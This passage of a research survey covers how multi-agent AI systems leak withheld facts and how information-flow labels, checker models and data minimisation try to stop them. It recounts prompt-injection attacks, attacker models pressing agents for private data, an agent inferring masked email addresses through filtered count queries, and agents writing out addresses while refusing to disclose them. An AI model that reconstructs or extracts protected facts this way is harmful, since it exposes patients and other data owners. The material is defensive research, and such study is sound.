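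The last figure is much too low. The agent pairs come from at most 485 scenarios, with about 357 pairs per scenario. Pairs from the same scenario share a task, a protected fact and often many messages. If a scenario contains no clue to the fact, all its pairs will fail. In the extreme case where all pairs in a scenario have the same outcome, the study has only 485 independent observations and the upper limit is about 0.6%. The single-channel cases come from the same scenarios, so their limit could be nearly as high.

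These limits also assume that the judge detects every reconstruction. People reviewed the cases it flagged, but the study does not report checking the ones it did not flag, or testing whether it could detect planted clues. If the judge catches only half of real reconstructions, each limit doubles. The recipient also had no information beyond the scenario's channels, so it could not have compared a booking request with two years of calendar entries unless the scenario supplied them.

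### Whether there was anything to infer

Each scenario in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* has two versions that differ only in the protected value. This design detects copying well, but it is poor at detecting inference from related facts. Suppose a patient has Crohn's disease in one version and migraine in the other, but both versions keep the infusions, the bowel examination and the old bookings. A reader who reasons from those details will answer "Crohn's" both times and be right only once, so over many such pairs the surrounding facts cannot help anyone choose between the two values. The only remaining clue would be something the records agent did differently because it had read the diagnosis, such as leaving out the bowel preparation for the migraine patient.

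One reply to this objection is that a correct inference in even one version of a pair would have counted as a reconstruction. If the original files had contained good clues, the judge should have found some successes in the originals, but it found none. So it matters whether the originals contained clues.

The scenarios came from AgentLeak. El Yagoubi and colleagues generated its synthetic values with Faker, a software library that produces realistic-looking names, numbers and addresses. They made each value look valid, so Social Security numbers have plausible area numbers and medical record numbers follow hospital conventions. But they describe no step for making the fields in a file consistent with each other, such as matching a patient's drugs to the diagnosis. Some scenarios include plausible statements in ordinary language, so a few may contain real clues, but neither study counted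 them.

Whether a withheld fact can be worked out also depends on the kind of fact. A reader cannot infer a randomly generated account number from context. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* does not say what kinds of fact its reconstruction cases involved, but it gives the mix for 3,262 disclosures used to test a detector. About half were formatted values such as account numbers and dates of birth, a quarter were mostly names and addresses, and a quarter were facts such as diagnoses or internal assessments. If the reconstruction cases had a similar mix, most of them involved values that a reader could hardly have inferred.

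The zeros are therefore reasonable evidence that these agents did not split a value across messages in a way that let a reader reassemble it, but they are only weak evidence that diagnoses stayed hidden, because a reader can infer a diagnosis from the treatment.

### Traces in an agent's behaviour

An agent can also reveal a fact by acting differently because of it. This is called an implicit flow. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tested for this using 244 pairs of runs in which the judge had found no disclosure in either run. It recorded 33 features of each run that did not include the protected value, such as counts of tool calls, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell the two runs in each pair apart. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 50.2% of the time after one turn, 56.6% after five and 50.0% after twenty.

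The study attributes the peak at five turns to how the pairs were built. The software always generated the same member first, so any effect of running first would look like an effect of the protected value. The assignment was also arbitrary, so a real behavioural trace would not be expected to favour one member. According to the study, the result is confounded, and a definitive test would need a random order or repeated runs of each scenario.

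The arbitrary assignment also means that even accuracy near 50%, the chance level, does not show that the agents' behaviour was independent of the protected facts. The first member might have Crohn's disease in one scenario and migraine in the next. A classifier trained across scenarios to recognise "first members" could then learn nothing about either disease, even if the agents treated every Crohn's patient differently.

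The study also checked whether a classifier could distinguish true pairs from runs re-paired across scenarios. The classifier did much better at this, with accuracies of about 71% to 87%. But two runs of the same task resemble each other whatever the secret is, and the study interprets the result that way. It would be more useful to predict the category of the protected value from the agent's behaviour. The study announces such a test but reports no result. Another option is to run each file several times with the same diagnosis and several times with a different one, then check whether changing the diagnosis changes behaviour by more than the usual variation between runs.

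### Combining harmless answers

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) ensured that a clue existed by dividing data among several agents so that the target fact could be worked out from their combined tables but not from any single one. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who combines their answers learns that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be checking himself for heart trouble.

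The attacker was a Qwen3-32B model that questioned the agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan for reaching the target, so it did not have to discover which facts to combine. They also wrote harmless questions that required the same kind of combination, to see whether a defence would block useful work. The study used 119 scenarios in all.

For each defence, the table shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker learned nothing about the target, then the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

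| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also considered a list of sensitive combinations and the past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Took several votes from one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
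| Shared their histories and voted together | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, the attacker learned at least part of the target in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios against Qwen3-32B, 65.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.5% against GPT-5. For Qwen and Gemini, these rates are identical to the success rates on harmless questions, so neither model showed any sign of recognising the sensitive ones, and the attacker's failures may have been ordinary mistakes. The "blocked" figures count every failure by the attacker, whether or not an agent refused to answer.

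Both forms of voting let a single vote block an answer. Joint voting preserved more harmless answers than the other strong defences, and with Gemini it gave the best balance in the study. Even then, the system handled both the sensitive question and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 61.8% of pairs. Joint voting also requires agents to share their questions and answers with one another, which creates another channel through which protected facts could leak. These percentages don't measure that risk. GPT-5 did about as well with only the list and past questions, so a capable model may not need the extra channel.

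These rates are meant to approximate an upper bound on leakage, not to estimate it in ordinary work. The researchers gave the attacker the plan, and it asks for facts that no assigned task requires. A scheduling agent, for example, has no reason to question the pharmacy, the laboratory and the insurer about one patient. Patil and colleagues do show that a 2025 model can combine harmless facts when it knows which ones to ask for, and that other agents will often supply them. Newer models may be better at both refusing and inferring.

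### An address the agent never received

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the data company Redpanda found that withheld facts could be reconstructed, although they were testing something else. They put a policy filter between agents and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which businesses use to track work and support requests. The filter can remove records, delete fields and mask text before a reply reaches the agent. Four models attempted 71 tasks.

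In four of the 1,065 trials with the full filter, the final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered the agent's context. The agents had worked it out from a person's visible name and the domain's usual address format (for example, first name, dot, surname). Some agents wrote out the address while explaining why they would not disclose it.

Four in 1,065 is about 0.4%. The 95% interval would be roughly 0.1% to 1% if the trials were independent, but they aren't, because the same 71 tasks were run three times in each of five configurations. In 20 of the tasks, another model acted as an attacker and pressed the agent for protected data over as many as 15 turns. Two of the four cases came from the study's main comparison. Both appear to belong to these attacked tasks, since the filtered runs had two failures in the attacked tasks and two in the main comparison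 as a whole. The other two cases came from agents that had no written rules about handling data, and the paper does not report whether an attacker was involved.

The count would also miss any agent that worked out an address without writing it down, because Millstone and colleagues found these cases with an exact search for the addresses. The reconstruction test avoids this problem by asking the recipient for a guess every time. It would also show where the leak came from. The filtered record leaked the address if the recipient learned the name from it, but added nothing if the recipient already knew both the name and the convention.

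### Counting rows in a hidden field

In another trial, an agent learned about a masked email field by asking how many records matched various filters. Two addresses contained "@partner", one contained "yara" and one contained "singh". The mask hid the addresses, but the database still used them to select which rows to count. The exact search recorded no failure because no complete address appeared. One judge model marked the reply as a disclosure of protected information, while another marked it only as revealing the existence or category of protected data.

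Millstone and colleagues call this a modern instance of the tracker problem in statistical databases, which Dorothy Denning and two co-authors analysed in 1979. Such databases answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. An obvious safeguard is to refuse any count that covers too few people. A tracker gets around this by adding many other people to a question about one person.

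Suppose a hospital's statistics tool refuses any count below five. A ward has 20 patients, and only one of them is 26 years old. An agent could ask:

- How many patients are on the ward? The answer is 20.
- How many patients on the ward are not 26? The answer is 19, so exactly one patient is 26.
- How many patients on the ward either are not 26 or have Crohn's disease? The answer is 20 if the 26-year-old has Crohn's, and 19 if not.

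Every answer covers at least 19 people, but together the answers reveal one person's diagnosis. The agent in the Millstone study did not need to combine answers this way because it could request counts for a single person. But the example shows why a minimum group size alone would not have prevented the leak.

Each query in such a series may look like ordinary troubleshooting, and an agent might narrow a search step by step just to find the right record. Testing one tool call at a time will miss what the series reveals, so the informed guesser needs to see all the queries and answers.

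### Why the results differ

| | *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* | Patil and colleagues | Millstone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues to the protected fact | Not built in, and probably absent for most facts | Present in every scenario | Present in some tasks, as names and address conventions |
| What the recipient did | Read what it received | Asked questions from a correct plan | Worked on tasks, some of them under pressure from an attacker |
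| Side information | Nothing beyond the scenario's channels | The plan and some background knowledge | Permitted records and the model's general knowledge |
| Result | No confirmed case | Some success in 29.5% to 68.9% of sensitive scenarios with the simplest defence | Four rebuilt addresses in 1,065 trials |

These results are compatible. Even the most capable reader cannot infer a random account number from unrelated text, but an address that follows a known pattern is easy to infer. The most important difference is probably whether clues were present, which would explain the zeros without assuming anything about how careful the agents were.

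The recipient's behaviour probably explains much of the remaining gap between the two positive studies. A recipient that chooses its own questions can collect every fact it needs, while one that only reads is limited to what others send. This is a reason to expect less reconstruction in ordinary pipelines than Patil and colleagues found. How much less is unknown, because no study here gave a guesser with realistic side information ordinary summaries and plans written from internally consistent files.

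Realistic data matters at least as much as realistic tasks when testing whether withheld facts can be worked out. The tasks in the scenarios with no confirmed case are closer to normal office work than puzzles with guaranteed solutions are. But Faker does not reproduce the many dependencies in real patient files, which arise because doctors choose drugs and examinations according to the diagnosis.

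### An experiment that would decide between them

An experiment could use 1,000 fictional patients, each with one of eight diagnoses, in realistic proportions. Clinicians would check that the drugs, test results, appointments and past bookings in each file fit the diagnosis. For each patient, a records agent would write a handover summary, a plan and a booking request, as its normal work requires. Its instructions would not mention privacy, and nobody would attack it.

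The experimenters would then compare guessers with different material:

| Material given to the guesser | What its accuracy shows |
|---|---|
| Age and calendar only | What the recipient could guess already |
| The same, plus a minimal form with appointment length, room type and deadline | What the task makes hard to avoid revealing |
| The same as the first, plus the agent's summary, plan or request | What the agent's own writing reveals |
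| The same as the first, plus all three artifacts | What they reveal in combination |
| The whole file without the diagnosis | Whether clues exist and the guesser can find them |

The experimenters would count artifacts that state the diagnosis separately and, in each comparison, test every guesser on the same remaining patients. They should also report how many patients each guesser could diagnose with near certainty, because an average can hide a small group whose condition is obvious.

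Two variations would connect the experiment to the earlier studies. One would change only the diagnosis line in each file, as *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* did. The other would let the recipient ask questions, either those its task requires or those in an attack plan like Patil and colleagues'.

A thousand patients would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If exactly one of the baseline and informed guessers is right for 20% of patients, the 95% interval around the informed guesser's advantage would be about ±2.8 percentage points. If half the patients were excluded because of direct disclosures, the interval would widen to about ±4 points.

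If the guesser can diagnose patients from the whole file but gains nothing from the agents' artifacts, then ordinary summaries and plans leave out the clues, and the negative result would extend to diagnoses. If the guesser gains from artifacts based on consistent files, but the gain disappears when only the diagnosis line changes, the earlier zeros probably came from how the study built its scenarios. Reconstruction would mainly be a risk from deliberate questioning if the guesser gains only when the recipient follows an attack plan. If the agent's request reveals no more than the minimal form does, rewriting the request will not help, and the hospital would have to change what the scheduling agent needs to know.

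## Carrying source restrictions into everything derived

The tests described so far can detect leaks between a hospital's agents but not prevent them. Information-flow control is meant to stop messages from reaching the wrong agent. The software connecting the agents labels the original data, copies the label onto anything an agent writes after reading it, and checks the label before delivery. The simplest version is reliable but very strict, because an agent that has read several patients' files may soon be unable to send anything to anyone. Much recent research therefore looks for ways to relax the labels, though these usually weaken the guarantee or reduce the agent's usefulness to some extent.

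### Labels on the hospital's records

Here, a label is the set of agents that may read a piece of data. Enforcement has four steps:

1. The hospital labels its data. The diagnosis gets the label {records, pharmacy}, because only those two agents may read it. The calendar gets {records, pharmacy, scheduling}.
2. The records agent reads both. The software combines the labels of everything in the agent's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. It keeps only the readers that appear in every label, which leaves {records, pharmacy}.
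3. The software attaches this combined label to whatever the agent writes next, whether that is a summary, a plan or the arguments of a tool call.
4. Before delivery, the software lists everyone who can read the channel and checks that the label includes them all.

If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the items in the context and *a* is the artifact, the rule for combining labels, called the join rule, is

label(*a*) = label(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ label(*x*ₙ)

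If *R* is the set of agents and people who can read the channel, the software may deliver *a* only if

*R* ⊆ label(*a*)

An artifact may go only to readers who had permission to read everything that went into it. This is Denning's lattice rule with sets of readers in place of categories of data.

The request for a two-hour fasting appointment gets the label {records, pharmacy}. The pharmacy agent may receive it, but the scheduling agent may not, even though the request never mentions Crohn's disease. A booking in the calendar fails too, because *R* then includes everyone who can open the calendar.

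Once the pharmacy agent has read the request, the restriction also applies to the agent's own messages, so those can't go to the scheduling agent. The software keeps labels in metadata, outside the text. This avoids the problem that Wang and colleagues found, in which models dropped written restrictions when they shortened a handoff. But memory and files must store the label along with the content, or the next agent to read them will treat the content as unrestricted.

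Many tools return data that nobody has labelled. *APPA* (2026), a design for enforcing labels around agents, gives such data a partial label, which lists the restrictions established so far and the sources whose labels are still unknown. A separate procedure can fill in a missing label later, and the guarantee holds if that label is at least as strict as the one a full annotation would give.

### How FIDES hides restricted data from its own planner

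*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that puts two labels on all data. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether an attacker could have written any of it. FIDES also keeps a label for the agent's whole context and updates it as the agent reads.

Ordinary code checks each tool call against two example policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The confidentiality policy is the delivery condition above.

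FIDES is designed to keep restricted data out of the context. Suppose the records agent requests a patient's file and the tool returns a telephone number and a diagnosis, each with its own label. The diagnosis has a stricter label than the context, so FIDES stores it in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to the pharmacy's tool, and FIDES then inserts the real value and checks its label. Because the diagnosis never enters the context, the context's label stays the same, and the records agent can still write to the scheduling agent.

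Some tasks require knowing what is in the variable. If the agent opens it, the context takes on the variable's label, which may block later messages. FIDES lets the agent instead ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the contents and limit the possible answers. For example, it might ask whether the appointment should last 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The answer keeps the restrictions of the diagnosis, but its label also records that it is one of three values. A policy can then release an answer limited to three values while blocking free text.

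### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This property requires that if all the operations from one run are applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their restricted parts, the unrestricted parts of the results are the same.

In the hospital, this means replaying the same tool calls with migraine in the file instead of Crohn's disease. The unrestricted calendar must come out the same. Because the replay keeps the calls fixed, it doesn't show whether the agent would have made different calls for a patient with migraine. Noninterference would cover that too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with a public effect after a call that may read restricted data.

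The proof treats the model as deterministic, and the guarantee also depends on correct labels. In tests, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although its owner might have shared it more widely.

### From prompt injection to accidental leaks

FIDES was designed mainly to stop prompt injection, but its confidentiality check should work just as well on accidental leaks, because it depends only on the label and the recipient. It would block "Crohn's follow-up" in a comment field whether an agent included it carelessly or an attacker requested it.

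The integrity check doesn't prevent accidental leaks. Costa and colleagues note that a system enforcing only that check treats any confidentiality violation in a trusted context as intentional. In the hospital, everything in the records agent's context may come from trusted staff, so the careless comment would pass. To catch accidental leaks, a hospital has to apply the confidentiality check to every delivery, including those not influenced by outside data.

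A yes-or-no answer can reveal an entire secret, as when the question is "Does this patient have Crohn's disease?" A confidentiality policy therefore has to consider what was asked and how many such answers the recipient has already received. A policy meant only to block an attacker's instructions might reasonably let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, because the answer has little room for such instructions.

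Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose tasks fall into four simulated settings. They paired each task with attacks hidden in the data that the agent would read. With GPT-4o as the model, they found by their own review that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none against FIDES with its checks on.

These figures don't measure accidental leakage, because in the tests FIDES hid data based only on its integrity label, not its confidentiality label. The tests also left out the software that restricts the second model to a fixed set of answers, because most of the tasks didn't need it. The experiment supports the enforcement method, but it doesn't show how many ordinary handoffs FIDES would stop, or how many it would stop unnecessarily.

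### Tasks lost to the checks

The checks also prevented agents from finishing legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last row totals the tasks that the team classified as achievable with a sequence of steps that doesn't depend on the data the agent finds.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
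| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks with steps that don't depend on the data | 95.0 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 |

With the four settings weighted equally, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with checks, so hiding variables recovered only a small part of the loss.

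The last row, which covers the tasks a perfect planner should be able to complete under the policies, helps explain why. In banking, FIDES was already close to that level, so a better model would gain little unless the policy changed. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids. In travel, FIDES was far below that level, mostly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models should reduce this kind of loss further.

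Hidden data can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, an agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It couldn't see the transaction descriptions, so it judged by the amounts and changed the password, which violated no policy. Similarly, a records agent that can't see the diagnosis might book a standard 30-minute slot. That would protect the patient's privacy, but the patient wouldn't get the colonoscopy.

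### When nobody may receive anything

The join rule can only remove readers. Suppose the records agent handles several patients in one session. The first patient's file may go to the pharmacy and ward A, and the second patient's to the pharmacy and ward B. After reading both, the agent can write only to the pharmacy. If it then opens a psychiatric file that no other agent may read, it can't write to anyone. A reminder to ward A about its own patient would fail, even if the agent used nothing from the other two files.

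*Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through programs that call language models, attributes the problem to models reading more than they use. The hospital wants to know which data the agent used, but the label records everything the agent read.

**Smaller contexts.** The hospital could start a fresh context for each patient. *APPA* keeps a separate label for each branch of a workflow, so what one branch reads need not restrict the others. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) suggests that an agent in a restricted session could get public information through another agent in an unrestricted one. These approaches preserve the guarantee as long as anything that passes between contexts keeps its label. But they can't help with a task that needs the restricted data, such as choosing the length of the colonoscopy appointment. They also rely on agents reading only what they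 need. In one of the FIDES tests, the agent requested a list of Slack channels although the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted list then restricted what the agent could do. Ntousakis proposes the separate sessions as future work and does not measure how many blocked tasks they would let agents complete.

**Finding the inputs that mattered.** *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds a subset of the context that produces a similar response, then generates the response again from that subset alone. If the reminder to ward A comes out much the same without the other patients' files, it no longer needs their labels. In more than 85% of cases in tests with agents, the method gave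 a less restrictive label than a baseline that asked the model itself to predict the right label. The figure does not show how much the method improves on the join rule.

Generating the response again is important for the guarantee because the new text can't copy a file that the model didn't receive. However, the method chose the subset by examining all the files, so its choice might still reveal something about the ones it removed. Methods that keep the original text and only delete labels are riskier, because a file with a faint influence may still have changed the wording. *Sightline* argues that such a method is reliable only if it also reports how often it misses a real flow.

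**Tracing meaning after the run.** *Ghost in the Agent*, by Cai and colleagues, presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that looks for evidence that a source affected a particular action. It searches for planted codes, then overlapping text, then similar meaning, both in the whole source and in short pieces of it. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained only neutral text. It also saves its record of sources between sessions. In one example, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and repeats it in a report three days later.

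Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of its misses involved repeated paraphrasing. Their version of FIDES did little better than chance, finding 108 flows and raising 106 false alarms.

The comparison is unfair to FIDES in two ways. Labels are designed to cover every possible flow, so a benchmark that requires evidence of an actual flow will count many of the resulting flags as errors. The FIDES baseline also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem connecting it to those frameworks than a weakness of labels. NeuroTaint, meanwhile, cannot prevent leaks because it examines runs after they finish. It could identify for the hospital which past bookings depended on a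 diagnosis, but the scheduling agent would already have read them.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, as a short program with explicit branches and loops. A checker works out the label at every step and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a rule. The model never receives the tool results, so nothing in a patient's file can change the plan. Later requests can reuse stored results, but the model receives only descriptions of them, and the software restores their labels when a plan retrieves them.

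This keeps a strong guarantee but makes the agent less flexible, because it can't change course when it finds something unexpected. On AgentDojo, using GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. About 53% of runs stopped because the plan failed a check, usually one for integrity. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks: four of 949 succeeded without the checks and none with them. So the checks added little protection against these attacks for the number of tasks they stopped. The experiment doesn't show how many accidental disclosures they would prevent, or how many tasks they would stop in that setting.

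A system could use graded labels, which estimate how much information flowed from each input, instead of marking each one as used or unused. *GIF* (2026) measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in each part of its input, then converts the result into a bound on mutual information. In one example, an address in the prompt had no effect on the output. *GIF* assigned it zero flow, while a method based on the model's attention assigned it 9%. *GIF* needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial model may not have. Its proof also covers only small changes to the actual input, so replacing "Crohn's disease" with "migraine" may be too large a change for the bound to apply. Someone must also decide how many bits of flow are acceptable.

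### Who may approve a release

Even a perfectly precise label would block the colonoscopy booking, because the booking depends on the diagnosis. If the hospital wants its scheduling agent to receive the booking, someone has to authorise an exception. This is called declassification, which means deliberately releasing something derived from restricted data to a wider audience.

The safest way to approve messages is probably with a rule that the hospital writes in advance. For example, booking requests could contain only one of three appointment lengths and one of four room types. Whoever approves the rule can examine the form, the list of readers and the possible values, without judging each message. But even a form this short can reveal the diagnosis, because three lengths and four room types make twelve combinations, enough to give each of eight diagnoses its own. Before approving the form,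 the hospital should therefore test how well a reader can guess the diagnosis from real combinations.

Some releases depend on the individual case, so the patient or a responsible doctor may have to decide. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that asks the data's owner for consent. Each request names the records, recipient, purpose and channel. That is a reasonable minimum, but the approver should also see the exact text, because "share my appointment details" might cover a time or a diagnosis. Consent should apply only to that release. FlowSeal's formal definition limits consent to the requested records but also moves the recipient into a trusted group that may receive anything, an ambiguity that a hospital would need to remove.

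People are also poor at reviewing long series of requests. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users approve prompts without reading them. A doctor who sees fifty requests a day may offer little more protection than automatic approval would.

FlowSeal uses a language model to try to reduce the number of requests. When an agent that has read protected records tries to send something to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model receives those records and the proposed text and returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. This model does not see the conversation, so a persuasive recipient can't argue with it directly. Ordinary code calls the model whenever a check is necessary, so the agent can't skip the check.

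Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against recipients who were trying to extract private information. At most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked in any test, as judged by a language model. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% for the best defence that relied on prompts alone. These results are strong evidence that an isolated checker helps. But under FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE, so the guarantee depends on that model's judgement.

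*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a gatekeeper that correctly denies access 99% of the time isn't enough against attackers, because they can look for the remaining 1%. Even without an attacker, the errors add up. If a hospital's agents proposed 5,000 improper releases a month, the same gatekeeper would let about 50 through. These errors might not be random, since a checker that doesn't recognise what bowel preparation implies could approve every request that mentions it.

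*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that nobody can prove such a checker correct, because there is no formal specification of what it should allow in each situation. One way to limit the damage from its mistakes is to let it block deliveries that the labels permit, but never approve ones that they forbid. Mistakes could then interrupt work, but they couldn't release anything the labels would have stopped. FlowSeal takes the riskier approach of letting its checker override a label, because agents could send very little if labels could never be overridden.

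### What labels on text can miss

When an agent reveals something by staying silent, there is no text to carry a label. FIDES doesn't prevent such implicit flows. NeuroTaint can detect some of them by testing whether an action would have happened without the source, but it runs this test only when an action occurs, so it wouldn't examine an agent's decision not to send a message.

SPA comes closer to a solution by labelling decisions. Suppose a plan says, "If the biopsy shows inflammation, ask the ward to free a chair on Monday." The condition depends on restricted data, so every step in either branch inherits its restriction. The ward isn't allowed to know the biopsy result, so the checker rejects the plan. The checker does this before any tool has read the biopsy, so the rejection reveals nothing about the result. Denning's remedy for implicit flows needs a list of everything the program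 might do, and the plan provides one.

SPA can still leak restricted information. If a plan's final display to the user would contain such information, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker instead of rejecting the plan. A marker inside a branch appears only when the branch runs, so a user who knows the plan can infer the condition. Errors can reveal information in a similar way. SPA stops when a tool fails, so if a step fails only for patients without a biopsy, the messages after it will be missing only for those patients.

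An agent can also reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, a recipient shares a list of true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but by deleting the false entries it confirms the rest. The same leak could happen without an attacker if a scheduling agent asked a records agent to correct a draft patient list. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, this attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal, whose checker compares the edit with the protected records. But FlowSeal checks only what agents write or share, so it would also miss a fact that an agent reveals by writing and sharing nothing.

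### Labels in deployed systems

Someone has to supply the labels, and labelling tools takes much less work than labelling every record. Ntousakis takes this approach in SAMOS, a gateway between agents and their tools. Each tool's label states whether the sources it reads from and writes to have high or low confidentiality. These labels are too coarse for a tool that returns both telephone numbers and diagnoses, so Ntousakis suggests either changing such a tool to report the sensitivity of each result or splitting it in two. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study of an attack on GitHub's tools, and Ntousakis names manual labelling as the system's main limitation.

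Many office documents already carry labels, but a bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that correct labels are not enough. Microsoft confirmed that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked "Confidential", according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. The bug was first detected on 21 January 2026 and affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. It occurred even when customers had set up data loss prevention policies, which are rules meant to stop this kind of processing (Willing, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, although threads in the Sent folder may have included incoming messages. Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February.

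The emails were in the users' own folders, so showing a user a summary of them would not by itself have exposed them to anyone new. Copilot failed at the first step, by reading data that the policy should have kept from it. That failure can also affect summaries, because software that ignores an email's label when reading it may have no label to attach to the summary, and a later delivery check would then find nothing wrong. A hospital can test for this by planting a labelled dummy record in every folder, database and memory store its agents can reach. It can then check that unauthorised agents can't read the record, and that anything an authorised agent writes from it has the right label.

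## Reducing what is passed on

Label checks can stop a message from reaching the wrong agent, but the hospital can't book a colonoscopy if the message it needs to send is blocked. It also needs messages that reveal little enough to be acceptable to send. A designer has five main options, and it makes sense to start with those that rely least on a model's judgement: keep the data from the agent that writes the message, send only the fields the recipient needs, replace prose with fixed values, redact according to who will read the text, and train the agents to reveal less.

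### Keeping the data from the writer

An agent can't reveal a diagnosis it has never read, whether in a summary, a log or its choice of tool. The colonoscopy booking may not require the diagnosis, because the doctor has already chosen the examination and an agent could book it from the doctor's order alone. Withholding the diagnosis protects against both careless disclosure and hostile instructions, though a reader may still guess the disease from the order. Withholding data does the most harm when the task depends on it, because the agent then has to guess or give up.

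*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to planning. Many agents send a user's files to a powerful cloud model, which decides what to do next. The PlanTwin system keeps the files on the user's side and sends the cloud model only a description of them. Local software works out what each file is for, removes names and passwords, replaces exact figures with broad categories such as "small" or "recent", and puts the result into a fixed form with no free text. If a developer asks for a security review of two program modules, the description lists only an authentication module, a payment module and a store of secrets. The cloud model can then request an audit of the modules, which local software runs on the real files.

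A hospital planner could work the same way, writing "if result 1 is positive, move treatment 1 forward" instead of "bring the infusion forward if the inflammation has returned".

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks with four cloud models. None of the sensitive items they had planted reached the cloud models. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its approved operations matched the expected ones. With Kimi K2.5, the average score was 0.843 when the model saw the full files and 0.808 when it saw only descriptions. Scores for two other models dropped less, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.832 to 0.689. The best small model that planned locally, with no cloud model, scored about 0.57.

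These scores measure whether a plan chose the right operations, not whether the work got done. All eight operations only analysed data, so the effect on performance could be different for an agent that has to change something, such as a booking agent. The local software also has to describe the files accurately. Simple rules did this better than a language model with 2 billion parameters, which lowered the average plan score by 0.09.

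### Sending only the fields the recipient needs

If the records agent does need the diagnosis, the hospital can still limit what the agent passes on, a practice called data minimisation. When the source is a structured record, ordinary code can copy the permitted fields into the message without relying on a model to select them. This could remove a lot of sensitive data, since the median AgentLeak scenario had 29 sensitive fields and needed only 3. To find out which fields a booking needs, the hospital can remove them one at a time and see which removals make bookings fail.

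Sending too little can also cause leaks, because the recipient will ask for what is missing. In the scripted conversations of *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, requests to confirm a value led to disclosure far more often than any other kind of turn. A short message that contains everything the recipient needs is therefore safer than an incomplete one followed by questions.

Selecting fields is harder when the source is prose, because a model has to decide which statements the recipient may see. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides this job among three agents. An extractor lists the events in a text, a checker classifies each as private or public, and a writer produces the summary. In the main test, three people discuss public business and a secret about a colleague, who joins later. The summary should include the public business and omit the secret. The table shows how often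 GPT-4o failed.

| Arrangement | Revealed the secret | Omitted public information | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent told to follow the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
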